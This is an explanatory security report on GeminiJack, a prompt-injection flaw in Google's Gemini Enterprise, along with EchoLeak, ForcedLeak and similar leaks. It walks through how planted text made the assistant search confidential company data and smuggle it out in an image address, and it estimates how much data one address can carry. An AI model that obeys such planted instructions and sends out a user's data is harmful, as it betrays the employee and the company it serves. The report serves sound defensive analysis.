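| Instructions in the planted document | The attacker | To direct the model |
| Email asking managers for their spending figures | A colleague | To inform |

Developers usually label which text comes from the user and which from a search, but the model reads those labels as tokens, like the rest of the text. It learns during training to give more weight to text under some labels than others. Within the model, only this learned tendency separates instructions from retrieved text, and the right wording can overcome it. Noma's researchers told Infosecurity Magazine that the flaw exploits the "trust boundary" between content that users control and the model's processing of instructions.

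In SQL injection, the older attack in David C's title, a website inserts a visitor's text into a database command, and a malicious visitor types something that the database treats as part of the command. The standard remedy is to send the command and the text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separate channel, because it has to read the retrieved passages to answer from them.

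Developers also can't simply train a model to disregard every instruction in a retrieved passage. The email to managers in the table is also an instruction, and if an employee asks what is still outstanding for the budget, a good assistant reports that managers have to send in their figures. The model therefore has to understand both this instruction and the attacker's, which may be worded just as politely, without carrying out either.

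### What the planted text asked for

The planted text contained instructions to run a search and put the results in an image address. The sample search terms are ordinary business words. Noma's description, as Paganini quotes it, gives "budget", "finance" and "acquisition", while SecurityWeek lists "confidential", "legal", "salary" and "API key". An API key is a code that lets one program use another, so a stolen one could give the attacker access to further systems.

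The attacker needed no inside knowledge, as Ticong points out, because words like these appear in almost any company's files, and the company's own search engine found the valuable ones. But broad terms could also return a lot of worthless mail. Many companies, for example, put "confidential" at the foot of every email. Searching for "acquisition" or "API key" would probably return fewer and more useful results.

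The employee could still get a normal answer because the planted text added a task without replacing the original one. According to SC Media, the model would follow both sets of instructions. This also makes the attack harder to filter out. The best-known injections tell the model to ignore its previous instructions, and a filter can look for that phrase, but GeminiJack did not need it. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

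### A second search, or a selection from the first

The public account doesn't make clear how the model obtained the data. Noma says that the model executed the instructions "across all Workspace data sources". This could mean that the model started a new search with the attacker's terms, or that the employee's search had already retrieved passages from every source and the model only picked out the ones the attacker wanted. *Stream answers using agentic retrieval*, a 2026 Google Cloud page about Agent Search, explains that even an ordinary search with a single round of retrieval queries all of an app's data stores at once.

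The two readings differ greatly in how much data an attacker could reach. If the model only selected from the first results, the attacker in the example would get the finance department's budget and the email to managers. A request for salaries would produce nothing unless one of those passages mentioned them. If the model ran a new search, the attacker could reach anything the employee could read, because the attacker's terms determined the results.

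Even a new search would not return every document at once. According to Google Cloud's instructions for one way of querying Gemini Enterprise, the model can take up to five steps, and developers who want more than ten search results have to use a different method. Five steps with ten results each would return 50 results, which could include very damaging documents but would be far less than the "entire document repositories" Noma claimed. This estimate is rough because Google recommends another method for querying the assistant and Noma may have used a different configuration.

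Gemini Enterprise, at least, probably runs a new search. The best evidence is an April 2025 copy of Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for programmers who call the assistant from their own software. This copy predates Noma's report. According to the page, the assistant in its normal mode "may trigger a few searches and call actions", and it uses all connected data stores unless the programmer names particular ones. A separate research mode runs many searches. The page also includes a sample progress message about an internal search of HR documents for benefits. Another version of the reference lists Vertex AI Search as one of the assistant's tools, which are programs the model can call while working on an answer.

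The planted text could influence a later search only if the model read the results of an earlier one first. Running several searches doesn't guarantee this, because the system could derive them all from the employee's question before the model had read any results. A Google Cloud page describes a process that would meet the condition, which it calls multi-step reasoning. If asked how many years Google took to reach a billion dollars in revenue, the model searches for the founding date, reads that it was 1998, and then searches for revenue since 1998. In the same way, a planted document in the first set of results could supply the terms for the second search. But the page gives the default number of steps as five in one place and one in another, and with a single step there would be no second search to influence.

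Later documentation also supports this. Sample output from 24 November 2025 in Google Cloud's *Cómo obtener resultados de la búsqueda de StreamAssist* includes planning notes that the model wrote before answering, with headings about forming a search strategy and then searching. According to Google Cloud's *Chat with the assistant*, broad questions can lead the assistant to search more sources and take more steps, and a request for everything confidential is very broad.

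SC Media's account of the attack also fits a new search better, because the planted text in that account instructs Gemini to complete its own search. None of this proves what happened in Noma's test. A record of the assistant's searches would, but the coverage does not include one.

The answer may also differ between the two products. In 2026, Google still let only approved customers use agents that search repeatedly in Agent Search, the later name for Vertex AI Search. An application that searched only once would have exposed much less data, unless its developers had added further searches themselves.

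### Google's defenses around the model

Google described its protections in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* on 13 June 2025, either eight days or just over five weeks after Noma's report, depending on how one reads Noma's date. The post covers Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app but does not mention Agentspace, so it does not show that the product Noma attacked had all of these protections. Three of them concern how the model handles untrusted text.

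**Adversarial training** changes the model itself. Google DeepMind (2025), which calls the process model hardening, used an automated system to generate injections aimed at sensitive information in realistic situations. It then trained Gemini to ignore the planted instructions and answer the user's request. Any product that uses a hardened model benefits. Gemini Enterprise may be one, but the coverage does not identify which Gemini version Noma tested. Training covers only the attacks that developers have thought of or generated, and attackers will look for others.

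**Content classifiers** are separate models that check emails and files for malicious instructions. The system removes any material that a classifier flags and answers from the rest, or blocks the answer if all of the material is flagged. In the budget search, a working classifier would have discarded the attacker's document and left the other two passages, though one that was too strict might have discarded the email to managers too. Google was still introducing these classifiers when it published the post.

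**Security thought reinforcement** is Google's name for surrounding retrieved content with reminders to stick to the user's task and ignore hostile instructions. It takes little effort to add and needs no retraining. But the reminders enter the same sequence of tokens as the attacker's text, so like that text, they can influence the model but can't guarantee that it obeys.

Google also asks users to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting calendar events. This would probably not have interrupted GeminiJack, because a search assistant that asked permission before each search would be hard to use. The post's remaining measures deal with links and images in the finished answer, and with telling users when Google has stopped an attack.

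Several imperfect defenses can be much stronger together than any one alone. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of planted instructions, and the model would follow 10% of them without the classifier. With both defenses, only 0.5% of attacks succeed if the model is no more likely to follow the instructions the classifier misses than the rest. That assumption may well be wrong, because a request that sounds like routine office business could get past both. In the worst case, the model follows every instruction the classifier misses, and 5% of attacks succeed.

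### How often injected instructions succeed

The usual measure of a model's resistance to such attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The rate means little without the test conditions. A model may resist a fixed list of known attacks and still fail against an attacker who sees each refusal and adjusts the wording. The rate for a model alone can also differ from the rate for a product with classifiers and other protections.

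Google has mostly described its progress without giving figures. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that hardening had lowered the attack success rate without much effect on normal tasks. In April 2026, Gavish (2026), who works on Google's generative AI security team, wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Gemini had become "significantly more adept" at disregarding injected instructions. He also describes a sensible way to measure this. The team collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, generates variants, and runs them against Gmail, Docs and other applications with and without a given defense.

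But neither Gavish nor the June 2025 post reports how often Gemini follows planted instructions. Both concern the Workspace assistant, and Gemini Enterprise may have different protections. Chang and colleagues ran their planted-email test on an OpenAI model from 2024, so it is a poor guide to Gemini models from 2026.

Even a low success rate can leave a company exposed, because an attacker can easily send more emails, and each attempt raises the chance that at least one succeeds. At a success rate of 1%, 100 independent attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. Cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. These figures count only attempts in which the planted item reaches the model, so the attacker would have to send more emails to allow for those that no search retrieves.

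Real attempts are not independent, because a model that ignores one wording will probably ignore it again. Sending 100 copies of the same email is therefore much less likely to work than sending 100 different ones. But an attacker who can get an account with the product can test wordings there first, by planting items, running the searches and keeping the wording that works best. The first email to a real company might then be far more likely to succeed than the average untested attack.

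David C expects that attackers will often have to refine their method, and advises companies to log what the model reads and writes and which tools it calls, since failed calls may be an early sign of an attack. This helps only if attackers test their method on the company's own system.

### Whether the weakness can be removed

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. Training a model to put instructions above data, or marking the data more clearly, can make attacks harder, but he sees both methods as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks one. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that its developers can't repair it as they could the compiler in the earlier example. He adds that a language model may not suit a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

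He also warns that companies, which are now adding language models to most of their applications, could repeat the history of SQL injection without an equivalent remedy. SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults made the attack rare, but only after a decade of breaches.

David C presents his argument about current models as a strong possibility, not a proof. It might not apply to a future model that read instructions and data through separate channels. Google does not seem to dispute his main point. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem that "you 'solve' and move on", and describes defense as a continuous process of finding attacks and retraining against them. The two differ more in emphasis: Google puts considerable effort into making the model resistant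 to attacks, while David C would put more into ordinary software that limits what a model can do once an attack succeeds.

David C himself argues that a system can be reasonably safe even if its model is not, which is the best reply to a pessimistic reading of the NCSC's position. He points to work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich on designing systems so that untrusted text cannot trigger harmful actions. Google has since adopted a similar idea in its developer platform. According to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, the platform can check each tool call an agent proposes against the user's intent before the call runs. GeminiJack would be a difficult test for such a check. If a user asked for budgets, a search for API keys would look out of place, but a search for salaries would not, because most budgets include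 salaries.

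## How an image request carried the data out

GeminiJack only needed the model to write an answer containing an image tag, a short piece of HTML (the code behind web pages) that gives the browser the address of a picture. When the employee's browser displayed that answer, it sent the data to the attacker.

### From an answer to a web request

Once the model had collected the data, the theft took four more steps:

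1. Writing. The model answers the question about budgets and adds an image tag. The address in the tag names the attacker's server and ends with the collected text.
2. Rendering. The chat page turns the model's raw text into headings, bold type and pictures. Gemini Enterprise left the tag in place at this stage.
3. Fetching. The browser asks the attacker's server for the picture. Most web pages consist of many separate files, often from several servers, so browsers fetch images without asking the user.
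4. Logging. The server records the address of the request, as web servers normally do, and can send back a real picture.

Suppose one of the company's emails contains the words "offer expires Friday". The browser might then request this address, which uses an ending reserved for examples and leads nowhere:

`https://images.example/chart.png?note=offer%20expires%20Friday`

The first part of the address names the server and the file. Everything after the question mark is extra information for the server. An ordinary website might use it to request a picture in a certain size. An address can't contain spaces, so %20 stands for each one. The attacker has the text as soon as the request arrives, so the server can ignore the extra information and return the same chart every time.

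Sasi Levi of Noma told TechFinitive that Google "didn't filter HTML output", so loading the image sent a request to the attacker's server. This flaw was in the page that displayed the answers and was separate from the model's tendency to follow planted text. Removing the image tag before the page displayed the answer would have stopped this version of the attack, even if the model had followed all of the attacker's instructions.

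The method was about two years old. *Hacking Google Bard*, a post on a security researcher's blog, Embrace The Red, describes a 2023 attack on the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. Bard had just gained access to users' Gmail and Drive. The researcher planted instructions in a Google Doc, taking ten tries to get the wording right, and Bard put the first 20 words of the user's conversation into an image address. The researcher also warned that attackers could share such Docs with people who had not asked for them, which is how Noma later planted its budget document. Google learned of the flaw on 19 September 2023 and confirmed a month later that it had fixed it.

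An employee would have been unlikely to notice the image. In 2024, Embrace The Red demonstrated a similar leak in Google AI Studio, a tool for developers, using a transparent image one pixel wide.

### How much text fits in one address

Noma did not verify how much data one request could carry, but the limit can be estimated from the software involved. HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request pages and images, sets no maximum address length. It only recommends that software support at least 8,000 bytes for the first line of a request, which contains the address.

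Common web servers have default limits close to that figure. Apache accepts 8,190 bytes by default, according to Tenable's *CIS Apache HTTP Server 2.4 Benchmark v2.0.0 Level 2.audit*, a file for checking a server's security settings. O'Reilly's *Nginx HTTP Server* gives nginx's default as eight kilobytes, beyond which the server returns an error. In *default large_client_header_buffers' buffer size should be 8K as compatible with Apache's one*, Sysoev (2009) changed the nginx default to match Apache's.

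About 50 of Apache's 8,190 bytes go to the fixed parts of the request, such as the server's file name, which leaves 8,140. An average English word has about five letters, and the encoded space after it takes three bytes, so each word needs eight:

8,140 / 8 ≈ 1,000 words.

Punctuation and line breaks would lower this word count a little. Writing each space as a plus sign, as Embrace The Red did in both demonstrations, would raise it to about 1,350. Text in other scripts takes more room. A Japanese character usually needs nine bytes when encoded, so the same address would hold only about 900 characters. A thousand English words is a long email, which fits Levi's statement that Noma had extracted lengthy emails.

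However, these are default settings on a server that the attacker controls, so the attacker could raise the limit or choose software without one. The Apache file recommends lowering the limit to 512 bytes, but that advice is meant to protect the server's owner, who in this case is the attacker. According to Go's *net/http*, a bug report about the web server built into the Go programming language, that server did not check the length of addresses separately.

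The browser and the model set looser limits. Chrome accepts addresses of up to two megabytes, or about 260,000 words at eight bytes each. The model would reach its limit first. Gemini 2.0 Flash, from early 2025, could write at most 8,192 tokens in one answer, or about 6,000 words at three quarters of a word per token. The Gemini 2.5 models could write about 65,000 tokens, or about 49,000 words. Fewer words than that would fit in the address, because the model also needs tokens for the rest of the answer and for any codes for spaces.

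The attacker could also use several images to get past the limit on a single address. In the AI Studio demonstration, the planted instructions produced a separate image for each file, with a 60-word summary of the file in the image's address.

### Whether one injection could take years of email

These limits provide a test of Noma's claim that a single planted item could take years of email. If an employee keeps 20 emails per working day, each 100 words long, they accumulate 500,000 words in a year of 250 working days.

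| What sets the limit | Words in one answer | Answers needed for a year of email |
|---|---|---|
| One image, with default server settings | 1,000 | 500 |
| 50 search results of 100 words each | 5,000 | 100 |
| A model that can write 8,192 tokens | 6,000 | about 80 |
| A model that can write about 65,000 tokens | 49,000 | about 10 |
| Chrome's limit on one address | 260,000 | 2 |

The lowest applicable limit determines how much data one answer could have carried. The figure of 50 search results is the earlier rough estimate from Google's documentation. If that estimate is right, the results would have contained less text than the 49,000 words the model could output. One answer could have carried a long email or two in a single image, or perhaps several dozen short ones in several images. Three years of email would have taken hundreds of searches under most of these limits, and about 30 even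 with the longest model output.

Repeating the search might not have exposed more email, because the same planted item sends the same search terms each time and the results would mostly be the same. To work through a whole mailbox, the attacker would have needed many planted items with different terms or dates. "Years of email" more plausibly describes how far back a search could reach than how much one injection could remove.

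A later attack on another product gives some idea of how much data an attacker can realistically take. Willison (2026), a software developer who collects such cases on a blog, reports that a planted email made Superhuman AI, an email assistant, send out content from dozens of other messages. The user had only asked for a summary of recent mail. Dozens of emails is near the upper end of the estimate for GeminiJack and far less than an entire mailbox.

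An attacker who knows what to ask for loses little by being unable to copy everything, though, because the most valuable information is often short. An API key may have only 40 characters, and the price of a planned acquisition fits in a sentence. The model can also summarize the documents it finds. At 60 words each, 16 summaries fit in an address of 8,000 bytes.

### What security tools would have seen

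Noma said the attack bypassed endpoint tools and data loss prevention, according to Cyber Security News' *Gemini Zero-Click Vulnerability Let Attackers Access Gmail, Calendar, and Docs*. Endpoint tools run on employees' computers and look for malicious programs, or ordinary programs that behave strangely. GeminiJack installed nothing, and the browser loaded an image, as it does on almost every page. James Maude of the security company BeyondTrust told TechFinitive that the planted commands contain no executable code, which is what traditional controls scan for.

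Data loss prevention tools scan for sensitive material leaving the company, typically in attachments and uploads. To catch GeminiJack, such a tool would have had to check the addresses of image requests. Browsers encrypt most of their traffic, so someone watching the network can usually see which server a browser contacts but not the rest of the address. Some companies decrypt employees' traffic to inspect it, but the tool would still have to identify the text in the address as confidential. That is feasible for a credit card number, which has a fixed format, but much harder for a remark about a merger.

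Noma's claim is therefore plausible for the way companies usually set up these tools, but too strong as a general rule. A request for an image address thousands of bytes long, on a server nobody at the company has contacted before, is unusual, so a company that kept full records of its web traffic could have searched for such requests. An attacker could make them less conspicuous by splitting the text across several shorter requests. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, a practitioner's post from July 2026, also advises defenders to look for these attacks in outbound traffic, since there is no malicious program to identify.

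An outbound allowlist, which lets a company's computers contact only the servers on it, would have been more dependable. The attacker's newly created server would not have been listed, so the request would have failed whatever text it carried. Few companies can restrict all browsing this tightly, because their employees need the open web. Restricting what a single web page may load is easier, and is the responsibility of the company that makes the application.

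### Defenses in the page that shows the answer

The simplest defense is to remove external images from the model's answers before they reach the browser, though the assistant can then no longer show legitimate pictures from other sites. The filter also has to recognize every way to embed an image in HTML and in Markdown, a simpler formatting code that chatbots often use. Many chat pages display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the browser may request an image before a filter has checked the complete text.

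A content security policy, by contrast, is a list of sites from which a page may load images and other material. The browser enforces it by checking the destination of each request, so an unusual way of writing the tag makes no difference. But the browser does not check what the request contains, so the policy fails if an attacker can collect data sent to any site on the list.

The 2023 attack on Bard got around a Google policy that blocked images from unknown servers but allowed any address under google.com. Google lets users run small programs on one of its own domains, and the researcher used one to save the incoming text. Google fixed the flaw without changing the policy, and images still appeared, so the researcher guessed that Google had started filtering data out of the image addresses. More than two years later, Superhuman's policy had a similar gap. It allowed images from docs.google.com,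 where a Google Form can store whatever a request contains.

In September 2025, Noma published ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's AI agent platform, Agentforce, that exploited an outdated policy. The instructions arrived through a website form where potential customers leave their details. When an employee later asked the agent about that entry, the agent also gathered other potential customers' email addresses and put them into the web address of an image. Salesforce's policy still listed a domain whose registration had expired (Willison, 2025), and anyone could buy that domain for $5, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Salesforce learned of the problem on 28 July. By 8 September it had recovered the domain and restricted its agents to a list of trusted addresses. The instructions that Willison reproduces put the data in the image's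 address rather than in the image itself, although The Hacker News (2025) describes it as leaving "in the form of a PNG image".

Providers can also fetch images through their own servers and pass them on to the browser. This hides the employee's IP address from the outside site and lets the provider check the image. However, the provider's server still has to request the image by its full URL. If the server accepts any URL, it will send the stolen text to the attacker.

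EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, got past all of these protections. Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public accounts. The planted email read like a routine business request and passed Microsoft's classifier. Copilot removed ordinary links from its answers but missed those written in a less common format. Its content security policy blocked images from the attacker's server but allowed a Microsoft service that could fetch outside addresses. The attacker's image pointed to that service, which passed the request on to the attacker's server.

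Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer that used EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from an AI system in actual use, but that is hard to reconcile with the Bard demonstration almost two years earlier.

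Reddy and Gujral suggest that a provider that wants to keep showing images use a strict content security policy or a server that fetches only addresses the application has digitally signed. They expect either to block the automatic request but did not test this. Signing would help only if the application is selective, because an application that signed every image address in the model's answer would also sign the attacker's.

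The customer may also be unable to see the request when the provider's server makes it. In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's research agent, the agent contacted the attacker's server from the provider's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the request could therefore be missing from the user's browser records and the company's own monitoring. For the same reason, an outbound allowlist on the company's network would not have stopped it.

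OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule, which Embrace The Red examines in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI's systems automatically load only addresses that are already publicly known, so they would not load one that the model has just composed from someone's email. An attacker could still extract a little data by publishing many pages in advance and assigning a meaning to each, so that the model's choice of page conveys information. With 1,024 such pages, each request would carry ten bits, or about two letters. A random key of 40 letters and digits would take 24 requests, whereas GeminiJack needed only a small part of one. Embrace The Red suggests refusing to load the same address twice in a session, which would make this kind of leak harder.

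### Google's statement about EchoLeak

In its June 2025 post about layered defenses, published two days after Aim published EchoLeak, Google wrote that its "markdown sanitizer" identifies external images and does not render them, making EchoLeak's method of getting data out "not applicable to Gemini". By then, Noma had told Google about GeminiJack.

The statement can still be accurate, because Google's post covers only the Workspace assistant and the Gemini app, not the two products in which Noma found the flaw. Two other security companies give some support to what the post says about Gemini. Tenable reported on 30 September 2025 that Gemini no longer rendered external images the way it once had, although Tenable found another way to get data out through Gemini's browsing tool. Checkmarx also says that Gemini blocks such images, unlike Microsoft Copilot Chat, where Checkmarx's own demonstration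 had worked. But Checkmarx takes its description of the sanitizer from Google's post, so it adds little independent evidence.

Gemini Enterprise probably lacked this protection when Noma tested it. Google has not said so, but Levi's statement about unfiltered HTML and Google's confirmation that Noma's findings were accurate together suggest it. Levi did not mention a content security policy to journalists. If Gemini Enterprise had one, the policy must have allowed requests to the attacker's server or to another destination from which the attacker could collect the data.

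A narrower possibility is that the sanitizer was present but removed only images written in Markdown, leaving HTML tags alone. It may also have been introduced after Noma's test, since the test took place before Google's post appeared and the post does not give a start date for the sanitizer.

Google's record with similar leaks makes it more likely that protections differed between its products. In 2023, it fixed the same weakness in Generative AI Studio, part of Vertex AI. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* reports that Google confirmed that problem in 22 minutes, whereas according to Infosecurity Magazine, it did not acknowledge Noma's report on GeminiJack until August. The leak in Google AI Studio followed in 2024. In November 2025, as work on GeminiJack was ending, Google listed data exfiltration as a known issue in Antigravity, its new programming tool, according to Willison.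 If Google had a common filter for its models' output, not all of these products used it.

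## What Google changed, and what it has not explained

Google has confirmed that it mitigated GeminiJack but has not publicly explained how. The available description of the fix comes from Noma, which does not know the technical details.

### The changes Noma reported

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search work with the systems that retrieve and index data. It also separated the two products, so Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same model workflows or RAG as Gemini Enterprise. In a post quoted by SC Media, Noma wrote that the fix "addresses the core issue of instruction/content confusion". These could be overlapping descriptions of one project rather than three separate changes.

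Sasi Levi of Noma told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma did not know which modifications Google had made. Levi said they might include sanitizing content, changing parsing rules or restructuring the RAG pipeline.

Noma reports that Google addressed the core issue but does not know how, which is odd. Google may have described the work to Noma in general terms, or Noma may have repeated its attack and found that it no longer worked. The coverage does not report a retest. Even if the attack failed in a retest, that would show only that Google had stopped the attack Noma wrote. It would not show that Google had removed the confusion between instructions and content, which David C of the NCSC doubts anyone can do completely with current models.

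Some outlets made the repair sound more certain. Ticong wrote that Google had tightened the pipeline "to block hidden instructions", and Expert Insights wrote that the changes were meant to prevent the confusion. Ticong cites no evidence beyond Noma's findings, and Expert Insights adds only an advisory that it does not identify. Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that it had mitigated the flaw, without describing any changes. Google also uses "mitigated" for ordinary software flaws that it has fixed, so the word does not imply that the repair was partial.

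### Possible changes to retrieval

Noma's account places the repair mainly in retrieval. Google could have changed several things there, each with a different effect on the attack.

| Possible change | What it would stop | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Leave outsiders' files out of search results | Retrieval of a Doc the attacker owns | Retrieval of planted emails and invitations |
| Discard passages that contain suspicious instructions | The model reading the planted text | The filter misses some wordings |
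| Label retrieved text more clearly, or train the model against such attacks | The model obeying the planted text, most of the time | Some wordings still work |
| Fix all search terms before the model reads any results | The attacker's own search | Theft of whatever the employee's search returned |

Fixing the search terms in advance would be the most dependable of these, because ordinary software could enforce it no matter how persuasive the planted text was. But it would also prevent the assistant from using one result to find the next. Google's later documentation still describes an assistant that takes more steps for broad questions, so Google probably did not apply this rule to every search.

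Noma's mention of indexing suggests that Google may also have started checking text before adding it to an index. That check would protect only ingested sources, which probably did not include most customers' mail and calendars. To protect those customers, Google would have had to act when a search returned the planted email, or later.

There is little public evidence for any particular change. In February 2026, Google documented an ownership condition for Drive that would have the effect in the table's first row, but Google has not connected it with GeminiJack. The only evidence for the other three rows is Noma's general description.

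### A rendering fix is likely but unconfirmed

A fix to the page that displays answers would break only the last step of the attack, the image request.

Banning all images would have disabled two existing features. In March 2025, Google Cloud began offering developers a preview of answers that included images from a company's own data store, and by the end of July employees could ask the assistant to create pictures. Blocking only images from outside servers would presumably have left both features working.

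Google has not said that it now filters outside images in Gemini Enterprise, and the coverage of Noma's report does not mention such a change, so this part of the repair is an inference. It is a reasonable one because Levi had identified unfiltered HTML as the reason the image loaded, and Google already had a filter for outside images in its Workspace assistant and the Gemini app. Extending that filter to Gemini Enterprise should have been easier than redesigning retrieval, and the filter does not depend on the model detecting an attack.

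On the other hand, Noma could have observed a rendering fix more easily than any other change. If outside images had stopped loading, Noma could have confirmed it with a single test and reported it without Google's help. Levi's phrase "content sanitization" might refer to such a fix, but it could equally mean cleaning the retrieved passages before the model reads them.

If Google changed only retrieval, an attacker who finds wording that gets past the new checks could still send data out through an image. If Google also blocked external images, the attacker would need a second flaw to get the data out.

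### What separating the two products achieves

The separation is the most specific change in Noma's account, but it does not by itself stop any step of the attack in Gemini Enterprise. The product still has to search company data and pass the results to a model, so a planted email could still reach the model if the separation were the only change.

The main benefit of separating the workflows is that the next flaw is less likely to affect both products, as GeminiJack did. Separation also lets Google give each product only the abilities it needs. For example, a company that uses Vertex AI Search for the search box on its website doesn't need an assistant that can also search employees' mail.

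The disadvantage is that Google now has to protect two separate workflows, whereas a defense added to a shared one would cover both products. Google's record with image leaks shows that protections can reach one product long before another.

According to Google's 2026 documentation, Vertex AI Search, now called Agent Search, still retrieves passages and generates answers from them. A planted item can therefore in principle reach a model there too. Infosecurity Magazine's wording could also wrongly suggest that the product no longer uses language models or RAG at all, and Expert Insights' phrase "the former Vertex AI Search system" could wrongly suggest that Google shut it down.

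Google's documentation neither confirms nor rules out the separation. The Gemini Enterprise release notes don't mention it. Entries from August and September 2026 still refer to permission roles and metrics named after Discovery Engine, the programming interface on which both products were built. But the shared names are weak evidence that the products still share anything important. Companies often keep technical names long after changing the systems behind them, because renaming them would break customers' software. For example, when Google renamed NotebookLM Enterprise in July 2026, it kept the old addresses that other programs use to reach it.

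### Other changes in the same months

The release notes list two changes from the second half of 2025 that might look like parts of the repair. On 15 July, Google removed the setting for the model's standing instructions so that no one could override them. This blocks changes made through the assistant's configuration, but GeminiJack worked through a retrieved document. The date also makes a connection less likely, because Infosecurity Magazine reported that Google began the repair in August. If the standing instructions included warnings about planted commands, the change could have helped indirectly by preventing administrators from deleting those warnings by accident.

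On 31 October, while Google was working on the flaw, it began hiding the details of the model's thinking "to protect sensitive information". This does not stop the model from running a search or the browser from loading an image. It might have made an attack harder to notice, because an employee who had asked about budgets could no longer see the model planning to search for acquisitions. Google reversed the change on 27 July 2026. The assistant now shows its planning before it searches, along with a record of the tools it used.

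Google also added Model Armor, a filter for prompts and responses, on 15 September 2025. An administrator has to turn it on, so it can't be the fix Google made for all customers. The notes do not link any of these changes to GeminiJack.

### No public advisory or CVE number

A cloud provider can announce a repaired flaw in a security bulletin, and the flaw may also receive a CVE number, which identifies it in an international public catalog. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* does not mention GeminiJack in the 111 bulletins numbered from January 2025 to 8 June 2026, nor does its *Security Bulletins* feed in the 12 it carried between 22 July and 4 September 2026. Google also keeps two narrower lists for its AI developer platform, both titled *Security bulletins*. One covers generative AI and the other covers the platform more broadly, and GeminiJack is in neither.

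These lists are evidence against Expert Insights' statement that Google documented the fix in an advisory published on 9 December 2025. Google issued a bulletin on 8 December, the day Noma published its report, but it concerns Cloud Data Fusion, a tool for moving data between systems, and the next bulletin is from 7 January. The Gemini Enterprise release notes have no entry for 9 December, and the entries for 8 and 11 December cover other subjects. An advisory explaining the fix would also be hard to reconcile with Levi's statement that Google had not disclosed the technical details. Expert Insights most likely meant Noma's report, though Google could have published something outside these lists.

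None of these pages or the press coverage gives a CVE number for GeminiJack, and someone searching the CVE catalog could easily mistake another flaw for it. Tenable's *CVE-2026-1727* (2026) describes a critical weakness in Agentspace, the product's former name, but that flaw arose because storage areas had predictable names that an attacker could register first. Lutra Security's *Bucket Squatting in Vertex AI Search for Commerce* (2026) lists CVE-2026-19485, a similar problem in a different product with a similar name.

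Both flaws were on Google's servers and required nothing of customers, yet Google published them. It has done so for several others:

| Flaw | When Google fixed it | When the notice appeared |
|---|---|---|
| AI models' responses sent to the wrong recipients | 26 to 28 September 2025 | 21 October 2025 |
| Predictable storage names in Gemini Enterprise | By 12 December 2025 | 6 February 2026 |
| Predictable storage names in Vertex AI Search for Commerce | By 27 April 2026 | 26 August 2026 |
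| Missing permission check in Integration Connectors | 11 December 2025 | 4 September 2026 |

The delays range from about three weeks to nearly nine months, so the lack of a notice in December 2025 did not rule out a later one. But the Gemini Enterprise release notes still had none by 22 October 2026, almost a year after the repair. They contain only two security notices from January 2025 onward. One covers the storage flaw. In the other, on 7 May 2026, Google announced that it had accidentally exposed some programming interfaces and had since restricted access. That notice is three sentences long and has no CVE number, so Google does not need a full technical account to publish a notice.

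Google may not consider bulletins the right place for prompt injection. No entry in the two main lists mentions it, and most concern conventional errors in software or processors. Such an error has a definite cause and a fix date. A model's tendency to follow planted text has no fix date, although the failure to filter image tags has one.

### Why customers cannot fully check the repair

When Google repaired a flaw in Looker, its data analysis software, in November 2025, it told customers who host the software themselves which versions were safe, so they could install one and confirm the version number. For copies that Google hosts, it told customers only that it had already mitigated the problem and that they didn't need to do anything.

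Gemini Enterprise customers cannot inspect the code or compare it with the version Noma attacked. For some hardware flaws, Google gives customers another way to check a fix. When it repaired a flaw affecting certain protected virtual machines in February 2025, for example, customers could check the processor's software version in a technical report from their own machine. Google has not announced anything comparable for the assistant's retrieval or rendering.

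Customers can still test the product's behavior, though this works better for rendering than for retrieval. An administrator could put a harmless picture on the company's own server, get the assistant to include it in an answer and see whether the server receives a request. Anyone with an account can also read the page's content security policy, if it has one, because the browser must receive the policy to enforce it. These checks would not cover every way of writing an image tag, but they would give direct evidence about the route GeminiJack used.

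With retrieval, a failed attack proves much less, because the same text may work on one attempt and fail on another. Suppose the true success rate is *p*. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If that chance is 5%, then

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 failures in a row, a tester could be reasonably confident that the attack's success rate is below about 1%. That applies only to the wording tested, and a real attacker would try others.

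The result could also go out of date within weeks. Google added seven new Gemini models to the assistant between December 2025 and October 2026, and since 15 October 2026 administrators have also been able to offer Anthropic's Claude models. If Google's repair relied partly on training Gemini to resist planted instructions, that part would not protect Claude, which is trained separately, though filters outside the model could protect both.

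### Whether Google should publish more

There is a serious case for withholding details. If Google explained which phrases or patterns its classifiers look for, an attacker could word instructions to avoid them. Google made the repair on its own servers, so customers do not need the details to install a fix. A full account might also help attackers find the same weakness in unfixed products from Google or its competitors.

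However, keeping the defenses secret protects less than it might seem to. Noma has published the attack step by step, and an attacker with an account can learn much about the defenses by testing them. Some defenses also don't depend on secrecy. For example, knowing that a page blocks all images from outside servers doesn't help an attacker load one.

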